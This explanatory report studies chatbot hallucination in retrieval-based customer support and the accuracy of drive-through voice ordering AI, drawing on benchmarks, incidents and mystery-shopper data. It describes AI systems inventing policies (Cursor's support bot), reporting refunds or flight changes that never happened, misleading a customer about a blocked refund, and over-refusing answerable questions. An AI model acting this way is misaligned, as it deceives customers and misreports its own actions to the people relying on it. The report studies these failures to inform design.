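These two studies differ in subject, graders and setting, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much better one design is than the other. A company would learn more by having people check a sample of its own chatbot's answers, as the financial company did.

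### When the documents don't contain the answer

Suppose the customer accepts the exchange and then asks whether the shop will refund the £6 she paid for delivery. No document answers this, but the search still returns its five best matches. All five are relevant, and they might include the refund rule, the delivery prices and the exchange procedure.

The hardest case for a retrieval system is a question that the company's documents don't answer. A better search can find a missed passage, and someone can delete one of two conflicting pages, but neither fix helps when nobody wrote the rule down. The model has to recognise that the answer is missing even though its prompt is full of text on the right subject. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the signal to abstain came late and was often too weak to prevent an answer, which suggests why models often fail to do this.

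A chatbot's answer may give little sign that the documents supplied to it were insufficient. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) used questions about made-up news, which models couldn't answer from their training. They tested four ways of judging from a generated answer whether the supplied passages were enough to produce it. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, the methods ranked the sufficient set higher only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. They conclude that software should check for gaps in the evidence before the model starts writing.

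Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on this kind of judgment in *RefusalBench*. They started with questions that leading models could answer, then changed the question or its passages in 176 ways. Some changes removed a necessary fact, while others added a contradiction, an ambiguity or a false assumption. The mildest changes left the question answerable, to catch models that refuse too readily. This produced 1,600 tests with a single passage and 1,506 with several documents. Each model had to either answer or choose a code giving its reason for refusing.

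Claude Sonnet 4, the best model on single passages, refused correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 47.4%. The scoring is stricter than a company would need, because a refusal counted only if the model also chose the right reason, and a customer may not care whether the chatbot declines because of a contradiction or a missing fact. Refusing too often is a more serious problem. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on single passages, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

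Missing information was the easiest category for the models in RefusalBench, perhaps partly because the prompt offered refusal codes and the models used "missing information" as a catch-all for other problems. A support chatbot's prompt may not make declining such an obvious option.

DeclineCraft is closer to an ordinary support chat in this respect. Thakur and colleagues froze their copy of the Minecraft wiki at 31 March 2025 and wrote 700 questions that the frozen copy could answer and 300 about things described only in later pages. One of the 300 was how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The retrieved passages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but not copper. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and gave it zero points, when the correct figure is four.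 A shop's chatbot would make the same mistake if it told a customer that last week's new loyalty scheme didn't exist.

With five retrieved passages, the models replied that they didn't have the answer to 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, up from 17.1% without retrieval. In another 13.8% of cases they replied that the thing asked about didn't exist, and in the remaining 30% or so they gave an unsupported answer. Results varied widely between models. The figures below are for five passages, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible.

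| Model | Unanswerable questions: admitted lacking the answer | Answerable questions: attempted | Answerable questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

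Qwen3.5 27B was the most accurate of these models on answerable questions but answered "I don't know" to only about a third of the unanswerable ones. A company that tested it only on questions its documents cover would miss this weakness. Gemma's result may be inflated, because Thakur and colleagues also used Gemma 4 31B to screen the questions, and it had already classified all 300 as unanswerable from the passages.

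More searching made the models worse at abstaining. When they could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the share of correct abstentions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. In a smaller comparison of 11 models, doubling the number of passages from five to ten lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, at first declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and used it to answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the extra text and how much from the new searches. Still, a developer who measures only accuracy on answerable questions may adopt a search improvement that also produces more invented answers.

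The test covers one game and leaves out the strongest commercial models, so 56.4% isn't a reliable forecast for a company's own chatbot. A larger model may not solve the problem either. Among the models whose developers publish their parameters, larger ones were more accurate but not significantly better at abstaining.

Complete retrieval products also differ in how often they answer questions that their documents don't cover. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) compared products from OpenAI, Google and their own company, CustomGPT.ai. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The CustomGPT.ai product answered these anyway in 16.7% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%. But when the products did answer a question,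 all three were right at least 97% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little difference between them.

Google's product attempted 53 of the 54 trials where the documents lacked the answer and got 33 right, presumably from facts the model had learned in training. Training wouldn't supply a small shop's delivery charges. Eighteen questions are too few for precise rates, and the difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai could be chance. Google's product also ran on a cheaper model than the other two. But its prompt, like OpenAI's, included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, so a missing instruction can't explain its result.

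Stronger measures can make a model too reluctant to answer. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained specifically to abstain, correctly declined to answer 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes a similar effect from prompts that tell a model not to make things up. The prompts raised faithfulness scores, partly because one model stopped answering questions it could have answered from the text.

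### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, kept logging customers out when they switched computers. One customer asked support why. The reply, signed "Sam", described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek reported from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, explains that Sam was an AI system and that the policy didn't exist.

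Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell posted a correction on Reddit, writing "We have no such policy" and blaming an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces the statement from The Register, along with Truell's later comments on the forum Hacker News. The company had refunded the customer and begun labelling AI replies to support emails. A bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections had caused the logouts.

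In his statements, Truell didn't say which documents, if any, the bot had in its prompt, so outsiders can't tell which step failed. But the company was still investigating the bug when he first replied, so its help pages probably didn't explain it. The bot should have said it didn't know and passed the question to a person, but it invented a rule that sounds like those of many other software companies. The invented rule also made the bug harder to find, because customers who think a fault is company policy have less reason to report it.

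The story spread quickly among software developers, the people most likely to pay for Cursor. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations but gives no number, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also lists them only as reported. Air Canada had already lost a case, Moffatt v. Air Canada, over a refund rule its chatbot invented. Anysphere didn't give up on automated support, at least for its own staff. Nolan (2025), in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*, reports that by December 2025 Truell was saying an AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets.

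### Reporting a refund that never happened

The shoe shop's chatbot can wrongly tell a customer "I've refunded your card" because it writes the refund request and the message to the customer separately. To make a refund, the model writes a request in a set format, with details such as the order number and amount. The payment software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt before the model writes to the customer. Unless the developer adds a check, nothing ensures that the message matches the result. Even if the model never sent the request, it may announce a refund because that text is likely to follow a customer's agreement to one.

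Suppose a shoe shop owes a customer £80. The chatbot may request the refund, receive an error and still tell the customer it went through. Or the refund may go through for £60 while the chatbot tells the customer it was £80. The company's written policies can't reveal either error, because the evidence is in the payment system's records, which the customer can't see.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found similar errors in simulated conversations with airline customers. When a customer asked to move a flight to 22 May, the agent said it had checked availability and offered an 8:00 a.m. flight for an extra $20. It hadn't used the search tool and had made up the flight. Another agent got a customer's consent to a $69 fare difference and then charged $209. In what the paper calls phantom execution, the customer confirmed a change and the agent did nothing.

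A common test for such agents can miss phantom execution. It compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with what it should contain. If the airline's rules didn't allow a flight change, the database should be unchanged. An agent that promised the change and then did nothing will pass, although the customer now expects to travel on a different flight.

An agent may also promise something its software can't do. *Agent-Diff* lists this as a separate error. In the shoe shop, the chatbot might offer to arrange a call from the manager when it has no way to contact the manager.

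Newer models can report a failed action honestly and still mislead the customer. In a refund conversation from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.5 told a customer that the system had blocked the refund and that it couldn't honestly claim otherwise. It then advised the customer to request a manual review of the return as a defective item, after which the refund "should" arrive. The refund software had twice rejected the order as ineligible for return, and nothing indicated that a review would change this. The researchers classify the reply as deception, which is a strong word for a hedged prediction, but the customer would still have been left waiting for money that the shop had no plan to pay.

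## How a drive-through voice system takes an order and where it fails

A drive-through system has to work from speech recorded outdoors, often over a running engine, and reply almost at once, whereas a support chatbot usually receives typed text from a customer who can wait a few seconds. The drive-through system's job is otherwise simpler. The customer nearly always wants something from a short menu, and the system has to enter the order correctly in the restaurant's till.

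*Transforming NLU with Babylon* (Varzaneh, Voladoddi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that IBM developed for an unnamed restaurant. It consists of a speech recogniser, an interpreter that turns speech into order instructions, a dialogue manager that updates the order, and a synthesiser that speaks the reply.

### From the microphone to the till

Suppose a driver says, "Can I get two cheeseburgers, no onions on one of them, and a large cola? Actually, make that a lemonade." The microphone picks this up along with the engine, the wind and anyone else in the car. Noise-removal software filters out a steady engine hum fairly well, since it doesn't sound much like speech. A child in the back seat shouting "and nuggets!" is harder to handle, because the software can't easily determine whether the nuggets are part of the order.

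The microphone also picks up the system's own voice from the loudspeaker. The software has a copy of what it is playing, so it can subtract most of that sound, which lets the driver interrupt. If the subtraction works badly, the system may miss what the driver says while it is talking. It also has to judge from a pause whether he has finished. If it replies too soon, it may talk over a change to his order, such as a switch to lemonade.

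Next, the speech recogniser turns the sound into words or, in IBM's system, into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words. It makes mistakes even in good conditions. For *StarDrinks*, Zanon Boito, Brun and colleagues (2026) had 32 people in the UK order drinks from a coffee chain's menu, speaking into a computer's microphone. When they transcribed the recordings with OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 speech recogniser, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) was 9.2%. "Can I get a tall strawberry yogurt?" came out as "Can I get a tool to roll over your gut?"

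Product names are especially hard to recognise because they may not have been in the system's training data, and menus keep changing. Accents add to the difficulty. Restaurant Business' *Taco Bell is expanding drive-thru AI to hundreds of restaurants* cites the number of American dialects and ordering habits as a complication for the large chains.

The interpreter then has to work out what the words mean for the order. *PIZZA* (2022), a collection of pizza orders for testing such programs, shows the usual format. Each order lists pizzas and drinks with their number and size, and the format can mark a topping as unwanted so that "no onions" isn't recorded as "onions". For the driver's sentence, the interpreter has to add two cheeseburgers, remove the onions from one, add a large cola, and then replace the cola with a lemonade, presumably also large.

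Customers often make such corrections, and they also repeat themselves. Someone who says "cookie" twice may want only one. The system can also attach details to the wrong item. One interpreter that the IBM team tested turned a request for two scoops with sprinkles into two items of one scoop each, and split an "ice cream cone" into an ice cream and a cone. Upworthy's *Man shares simple 3-word hack to skip Taco Bell’s AI* quotes a customer who says he or she asked for onions and the system interpreted this as a request for three chalupas.

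The dialogue manager keeps track of the order and selects the system's next response. In the Mountain Dew clip, which The Daily Dot's *‘100% valid crash out’* (2024) also describes, the system kept asking for a drink the driver had already ordered. The clip can't show whether the speech recogniser missed the drink's name or a later part failed to record it.

Software must then match each item to its entry in the till, which has a code, a price and a list of permitted changes. If the restaurant has run out of lemonade but nobody has updated the till, the system will accept the order and an employee will have to explain at the window. The till may also require details that the customer left out. In one of Zanon Boito and colleagues' examples, a customer orders a cold brew without mentioning a temperature, and the correct entry contains none. If the till requires one, the system must ask or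 fill in a default. Defaults save time, but a system that turns a burger into a meal without asking charges the customer for food he didn't request. Fortune (2023) lists nine sweet teas, two pats of butter and four sides of ketchup among the unwanted items that customers received from McDonald's earlier system, though it isn't clear which stage added them.

Finally, the system reads the order back, or shows it on a screen, and asks the customer to confirm it. This can reveal an error from any earlier stage, but only if the customer notices it and the system accepts the correction. In *Who's taking your fast food order?*, Sataua (2026) describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor, phoned a pizzeria for one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI assistant kept treating this as an order for two pizzas, however often he corrected it. With no easy way to reach a person, he went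 to the restaurant, where employees blamed a bug that they later fixed.

### What a language model changes

Older voice systems recognised a fixed set of phrases. A developer might write a pattern such as "[quantity] [size] [item]", which matches "two large colas" but not "a couple of colas, big ones". When nothing matches, the system asks the customer to repeat the order. This is frustrating, but the system can only enter items that someone has put on its list.

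IBM's interpreter, Babylon, is more flexible. It is a small neural network trained on 250 million simulated orders to translate phonemes into a limited set of codes. It could recover "macadamia nuts" from a garbled transcription, while a simpler network left the nuts out. On 5,587 samples from real drive-throughs, its output exactly matched the correct codes 90.07% of the time.

The IBM team also tried two language models, Flan-T5 and BART, and rejected them. The models averaged 1.3 and 1.8 seconds per turn, compared with 0.08 seconds for Babylon. They also produced codes that didn't exist and did worse on orders with more than three instructions. Both are tiny and old by current standards, so these results are a poor guide to how often a current model would make such errors.

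Newer systems can put the whole menu in a language model's prompt. *Ready to Speak* (2026), a paper on generating text that sounds natural when spoken, uses such a prompt for a coffee shop. The prompt lists the drinks and their prices and includes an instruction to base responses on them. Lattes come in vanilla, hazelnut and caramel, and oat milk appears only under cold brew.

Suppose a customer asks this shop for a pumpkin latte with oat milk. A fixed-phrase system would find no match. A language model might reply, "One pumpkin latte with oat milk, that's $5.75," inventing a flavour, an option and a price. It might instead say that the shop has no pumpkin and suggest cinnamon, which the shop doesn't sell either. Both replies are plausible continuations because the training text describes many coffee shops that sell these things. The instruction to use the menu makes such replies less likely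 but can't rule them out.

A model can also add things to the order itself. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) includes a case in which a language model converted a customer's pizza order into a structured one and added a pineapple soda the customer hadn't mentioned. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) mentions videos of the chain's system taking orders for another restaurant's food. A till can reject an item that has no code. But unless the developer makes the system wait for the till's response before replying, the customer may hear "Sure" and find out only at the window that the item was rejected.

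In return, language models can handle far more of what customers say. Checkers & Rally's system can follow a driver who switches from English to Spanish halfway through an order, according to PYMNTS. Language models can also correct some of the speech recogniser's mistakes. Zanon Boito and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the menu and asked it to turn each transcript into a structured order. When they replaced correct transcripts with ones from the speech recogniser Whisper, the share of orders that were entirely right fell by 11.8 percentage points. When the prompt also contained three example orders, the drop was 2.7 points.

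Zanon Boito and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed the intended words. For example, Whisper transcribed "youthberry tea", which is on the menu, as "yuleberry tea", which is not. A support chatbot that fills a gap with a plausible guess may invent a policy, but guessing can help in drink ordering because the right answer is usually on a list in the prompt.

### Why long orders go wrong more often

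A customer who asks for a cheeseburger without onions and a large cola has given the system five things to get right: the burger, the number of burgers, the missing onions, the cola and its size. If each element is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that an order with n elements is entirely right is

pⁿ

If the system gets each element right 98% of the time, its chance of getting a five-element order entirely right is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If the customer also asks for extra cheese, no ice and a portion of fries, the order has eight elements and the chance falls to 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Roughly one such order in seven would contain a mistake. To get 95% of eight-element orders right, the system would need to get about 99.4% of elements right.

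This arithmetic can be checked against the StarDrinks results. The English test has 255 recorded orders containing 2,058 details, or about eight per order. The second column below gives the score on individual details, which combines how many of the requested details the model found with how many of its entries were correct. The third column is calculated from the second, assuming that errors are independent.

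| What GPT-4o received | Score on details | Whole orders right, if errors were independent | Whole orders actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript, three example orders | 98.0% | 85% | 87.1% |
| Whisper transcript, three example orders | 97.4% | 81% | 84.3% |
| Correct transcript, no examples | 94.5% | 63% | 71.8% |
| Whisper transcript, no examples | 90.0% | 43% | 60.0% |

The simple formula is close when errors are rare but predicts too many wrong orders when they are common, probably because errors cluster. A garbled recording may produce five wrong details but spoil only one order. Orders also vary in length, and longer orders contain more of the errors.

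Zanon Boito and colleagues consider even 87% too low for a system that serves the public. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a newer model might well score higher. But the volunteers sat at computers and could re-record an order if they didn't like the first attempt, which a driver with people waiting behind him can't do.

### 18,000 cups of water

A clip that spread online in 2025 shows a Taco Bell customer asking the voice system for 18,000 cups of water. The more detailed accounts of the clip don't report that the system added them to an order, although McGraw Hill lists the request among orders that the AI took. Many people took the clip as proof that the AI would believe anything.

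IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* reports that the clip was titled "How to Bypass AI". The customer calmly makes the request and, as he wanted, an employee takes over almost instantly. The article describes this as an automatic handover, but the BBC wrote that the order "seemingly crashed the system", and Cybernews' *Taco Bell AI drive-thru rollout stalls after trolls order 18,000 water cups* (2025) describes the loudspeaker sputtering out before a worker asks what the customer would like. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1274* also records a reported stall. In a similar clip described by Upworthy, a man asks for "one thousand waters" and the system replies, "Let me get a team member to help you." The reply suggests a deliberate rule for unusual requests, though the rule may not have been in place at every restaurant or at the time of the earlier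 clip.

On either reading, the problem was the quantity. A cup of water is an ordinary drive-through order, and the system told the customer nothing false about the menu. If the system crashed, it lacked a working limit that would send an absurd number to staff, but if it handed over on purpose, some kind of limit worked. The StarDrinks format limits the number of drinks to between 1 and 12, so software that enforced the format would reject 18,000 before it reached the till.

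A better example of a missing limit is McDonald's earlier system, which the BBC reports mistakenly added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to a customer's order. A limit wouldn't catch every mistake, since nine sweet teas could be a real order for an office.

The water clip embarrassed Taco Bell, and the chain said it would think harder about when to use voice AI. It kept using the technology, however. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reports that it had spread from just over 500 restaurants to more than 890 by July 2026.

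### Why an order is easier to check than a policy

A restaurant sells a finite number of things, so software can compare every line of an order with the current menu and reject any item, size or change that isn't there. A program can enforce this kind of rule perfectly, in the sense of Amer and colleagues' proof. Software can't check statements about a shop's returns policy in the same way, because no shop has a list of every true statement about its policy.

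The menu check shows only that an item exists, so it might have passed the pineapple soda, which the restaurant may well sell. The customer can spot that mistake because he knows what he asked for, and the read-back lets him object within seconds. If 15% of eight-element orders contain an error and customers correct four-fifths of those at the read-back, 3% remain wrong. Repeating the answer to the man who asked the shoe shop about postage would not have helped, because he didn't know whether it was right.

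Reading an order back to the customer works as a check only if the items come from the order record. If a language model generates the wording, the customer may hear "lemonade" when the record contains a cola, just as a support chatbot can announce a refund that the payment system rejected. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary software insert the recorded items into a fixed sentence.

Customers also tend to notice mistakes in an order quickly. They may spot a wrong drink at the speaker, at the window or, at worst, on the way home. By contrast, a customer may rely on a chatbot's invented refund policy for weeks before finding out.

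Drive-through customers also ask questions, such as whether a sauce contains peanuts or whether last week's two-for-one offer still applies. The customer can't check the answer, and the till may not contain it. A drive-through system can get these questions wrong in the same way a support chatbot can, and a false answer about peanuts could do much more harm than a wrong drink.

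## Measured accuracy at drive-throughs and what the chains decided

The best public counts of wrong drive-through orders come from Intouch Insight, a company that pays mystery shoppers to pose as ordinary customers, check their food and fill in a questionnaire. It sells this service to restaurant chains, so it gains from interest in drive-through performance, but it has no obvious reason to favour either AI or staff.

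Intouch Insight (2025) counts an order as accurate if the main item, side, drink and any special requests are all correct. An order is therefore inaccurate whether a cook forgets to leave out the onions or the speech recogniser misses the words "no onions". In 2026, one shopper ordered fries and received coleslaw. Because order accuracy measures the whole restaurant, even a voice system that never made a mistake would score below 100%.

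### Behind staff in 2025

The first results favored AI ordering, but they came from a small sample. In Intouch Insight's 2024 study, shoppers believed they had spoken to an AI on only 58 of about 1,400 visits, and they weren't sure on another 54. Order accuracy was 95% on those 58 visits, compared with 89% for the whole study. About three of the 58 orders were therefore wrong, and Intouch Insight (2024) warned that the data did not definitively measure performance.

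The 2025 study had a better design. In June and July, shoppers made 165 visits to each of 13 American chains, or 2,145 in all. They also made 40 visits to restaurants with voice AI at each of three chains that were introducing it. Order accuracy was 83% on these 120 visits and 87% in the main study. Shoppers at the AI restaurants also had to repeat their orders more often (34% of the time, against 22%).

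Intouch Insight then split the AI visits by who took the order. The AI took the whole order on 72% of visits, and 81% of those orders were right. On another 21%, the AI started and an employee took over, usually because the AI couldn't handle a customisation, a question or an unavailable item. These orders were right 95% of the time. On the remaining 7%, the AI only greeted the customer.

The two groups of orders aren't comparable, so the 14-point gap doesn't show how much more accurate people are than the AI. When someone notices a problem and an employee steps in, the order leaves the AI's group, so that group keeps the mistakes that nobody noticed. The handed-over orders also got a second listener. But they were probably harder than average, which makes their 95% accuracy more impressive. There were only about 25 of them, so one more mistake would have lowered the figure by about four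 points.

Customisation accounted for 13 of the 21 wrong AI orders (62%), and Intouch Insight called it the AI's greatest weakness. Changes to an item are hard for a voice system to record, but restaurants in general also struggle with them. In the main study that year, requests about ice alone accounted for 51% of inaccurate orders, and in the 2026 main study, 43% of inaccurate orders involved a customisation. The AI may well have been worse at customisation than staff were, but most of its customisation errors were probably of a kind that restaurants also make without AI.

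### Level with staff in 2026

Intouch Insight repeated the exercise in June and July 2026, again with 2,145 main visits and 120 at restaurants reported to use voice AI. This time the three AI chains were Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) reports order accuracy of 90.8% at the AI restaurants, up from 82.5% a year earlier (rounded to 83% above). The main study averaged 89.3%. Intouch Insight's page for the same study, *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), makes the stronger claim that AI restaurants went from trailing on accuracy last year to leading this year.

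The 90.8% accuracy figure probably includes orders that no AI took. The voice system took some or all of the order on 92 of the 120 visits and finished 77 of those orders. An employee presumably took the other 28, almost a quarter of the total, from the start. Getting 109 of 120 orders right gives 90.8%, but no whole number of correct orders out of 92 or 77 does. The figure therefore probably measures accuracy at restaurants that have voice AI, not the accuracy of the AI alone.

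This has a limited effect because only 11 orders were wrong. If all 11 came from the 92 visits where the AI took part, accuracy on those visits would be 81 out of 92, or 88%. If all 11 came from the 77 orders that the AI finished alone, its accuracy would be 66 out of 77, or about 86%, which is the worst possible case and still better than the 2025 figure of 81%. If the 28 ordinary orders contained three mistakes, as the main study's average would predict, accuracy with the AI taking part was about 91%.

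Sampling error is a bigger problem. If a restaurant's true accuracy were 90%, luck alone could easily produce 85% or 95% in 120 visits. For a share p measured on n visits, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a margin of 5.2 percentage points for the AI restaurants in 2026 and 1.3 points for the much larger main study. The margin for a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The table uses unrounded figures.

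| Comparison | Difference in order accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI restaurants minus main study, 2025 | −4.4 points | ±6.9 points |
| AI restaurants minus main study, 2026 | +1.5 points | ±5.3 points |
| AI restaurants, 2026 minus 2025 | +8.3 points | ±8.5 points |

None of the three differences exceeds its margin of error. In 2026, the AI restaurants might have been anywhere from almost four points worse than the main study to almost seven points better. Intouch Insight would need around 3,000 visits of each kind to confirm a lead of 1.5 points. It is fair to describe the AI as level with staff in 2026, but not ahead of them. The improvement since 2025 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though I would be surprised if it were due to chance alone.

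The 89.3% is also an average of all 13 chains, including Starbucks at 96% and Dutch Bros at 94%, rather than of staff at just the three AI chains. It may still be a reasonable estimate for those staff. In the 2025 main study, Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's scored 88%, 85% and 88%, and their average of 87% matched that of the whole study.

For some other measures, Intouch Insight compared the AI restaurants with ordinary visits to the same three chains. Total time was almost the same, at 5 minutes 14 seconds with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds without. The AI restaurants' apparent lead of about 20 seconds from order to exit in 2025 came from a comparison with all 13 chains, some of them slow. Shoppers heard a suggestion to buy something extra on 79.2% of visits to the AI restaurants, 20 percentage points more than at the same chains' other restaurants.

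Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat part of their order, and 21.7% found the AI difficult to deal with. One shopper wanted chili as the side in a combo meal, but the system apparently entered fries by default, and the shopper paid for an extra side.

### Few interventions can hide many wrong orders

In 2026, the AI finished 77 of the 92 orders it began, or 84%, without human help. The equivalent figure for 2025 is about 77%, excluding visits where it only greeted the customer.

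PYMNTS attributes a much lower figure, 40%, to *QSR Magazine*'s 2026 drive-through report, though it also concerns mystery shoppers at the same three chains in the same year. Even as a share of all 120 visits, 77 orders come to 64%. The previous year's figures also differ. If 40% was double the previous rate, that rate was about 20%, whereas Intouch Insight reported that the AI took the whole order on 72% of visits. The most likely explanation is a stricter definition of intervention. If the AI enters every item and an employee then confirms the total, the order might be counted as completed by the AI under one definition and as an intervention under another. Nothing published confirms the reason for the difference, so neither 84% nor 40% is a safe basis for planning how many staff a restaurant needs.

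Even an agreed completion rate would be a poor measure of accuracy, as a separate study from January 2025 illustrates. For Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers made 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI, 40 each at Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Every order included a main item, a side, a drink and at least one customisation. The AI completed 89 orders without help, and an employee stepped in on 26. Of the shoppers passed to an employee, 42% blamed a glitch. One reported that the AI had added five salads to the order.

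The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* matches the intervention rates to the chains. The counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Chain | Employee stepped in | Order accuracy | Shoppers who found the AI "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% (1 of 40) | 78% (31 of 40) | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% (12 of 40) | 93% (37 of 40) | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% (13 of 40) | 80% (32 of 40) | 23% |

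Bojangles had almost no interventions and the lowest accuracy. Its shoppers were also the most likely to call the experience easy, perhaps because a system that never hesitates feels smooth and customers don't find the mistakes until they open the bag. At Taco Bell, employees stepped in on nearly a third of orders, and accuracy was above the 89% benchmark from the 2024 study. Perhaps they were catching the kinds of errors that went uncorrected at Bojangles. But Wendy's had just as many interventions as Taco Bell and far more mistakes. With 40 visits per chain, the 15-point gap between Bojangles and Taco Bell is only about as large as its margin of error.

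In Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?*, a shopper describes asking for a Dr Pepper with light ice. The system replied that the option was unavailable and dropped the drink from the order, so the shopper had to order it again. If the shopper hadn't noticed the drink was missing, the AI could have completed an incorrect order without help.

### What the companies' own figures count

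Restaurant chains and their suppliers publish higher numbers than mystery shoppers do, but those numbers often measure something different. Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands with the same owner, tried voice AI in 2021 and began a wide rollout in 2022. Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Checkers and Rally’s To Put AI Tech in the Drive-Thru* relays the company's claim of "a high level of automation and accuracy", backed by a figure of over 98%. That figure is the share of orders completed with minimal intervention from restaurant employees, not the share that were correct. It allows for some employee help, and it wouldn't reflect help from any remote workers acting for the supplier.

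QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) cites a news release that gives the chain's system, Bo-Linda, a "98% success rate". If success meant that customers got exactly what they ordered, Bojangles would beat every chain in Intouch Insight's 2026 study, where Starbucks came top with 96%. It probably means that the AI finished the order, which would fit the mystery shoppers' 3% intervention rate and be compatible with their 78% accuracy. A completion rate can't show whether Bo-Linda has become more accurate since January 2025.

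Hi Auto, which supplies Bo-Linda, separates completion from accuracy more clearly, reporting 93% and 96% respectively across 100 million orders a year for all its customers. If the 96% applies to the completed orders, the system handles about 89% of all orders correctly without staff help (0.93 × 0.96). These are the supplier's own figures, and if the accuracy figure covers only what the system enters in the till, it leaves out kitchen mistakes, which the mystery shoppers count.

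### What the chains decided

*Checkers & Rally's rolls out Spanish AI at drive-thrus* (Detwiler, 2023) describes the chain's 2022 rollout as systemwide. Foodservice Equipment Reports describes a plan for company-owned restaurants only, which fits better with the chain still expanding the rollout four years later. Wendy's followed in 2023 with FreshAI. Fortune (2024) reports that service in the first test, in Columbus, Ohio, was 22 seconds faster than the regional average, and calls the subsequent rollout "fairly judicious" for a chain of over 7,000 restaurants.

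McDonald's ended its test with IBM in 2024, but Fortune (2026) reports that it now works with Google on AI systems. Taco Bell, by contrast, was expanding its use of voice AI in the summer of 2024. *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024) reports that more than 100 of the chain's restaurants in 13 states used the technology, and that company officials credited it with better order accuracy, shorter waits and higher profits.

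Taco Bell expressed doubts publicly in 2025, after its system had handled two million orders, a figure repeated in a supplier's blog post, Loman AI's *AI Drive-Through Technology* (2026). You can't tell from a handful of viral videos whether the error rate was 1% or 20%, since even a 1% rate would have produced 20,000 bad orders, more than enough to account for the videos. Taco Bell still expanded the system to more than 890 restaurants. By July 2026 these were spread across 38 states, and the chain was extending its partnership with the supplier Omilia, as Revell reports.

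By then Taco Bell was also arguing for AI ordering on the grounds that employees quit less often when they no longer have to take every order over a headset, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). This is plausible, since workers taking orders have to listen over road noise while a queue builds up. But the claim comes from the company, and restaurants that got the AI early may have differed from the rest in other ways.

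Staff turnover and the extra selling help explain why chains kept expanding when the AI was, at best, about as accurate as their employees. An equally accurate order-taker is still useful to a restaurant if it offers every driver a dessert and frees an employee to pack bags. This reasoning was weaker in 2025, when measured accuracy was lower, although shoppers didn't seem to mind. Overall satisfaction that year was 97% at AI restaurants and 91% in the main study. Intouch Insight suggested that novelty was part of the reason, and in 2026 the two figures were almost equal, at 94.2% and 93.8%.

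Several chains expanded their use of voice AI, or planned to, in the second half of 2026. Bojangles went from having Bo-Linda in about 200 restaurants in early 2025 to nearly 500 by October 2026, and planned to add another 100 by mid-2027. Checkers and Rally's voice AI was taking 1.1 million orders a month by December. PYMNTS reports that the number of orders needing help from the crew had halved since January, and that the company plans to have the system in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027.

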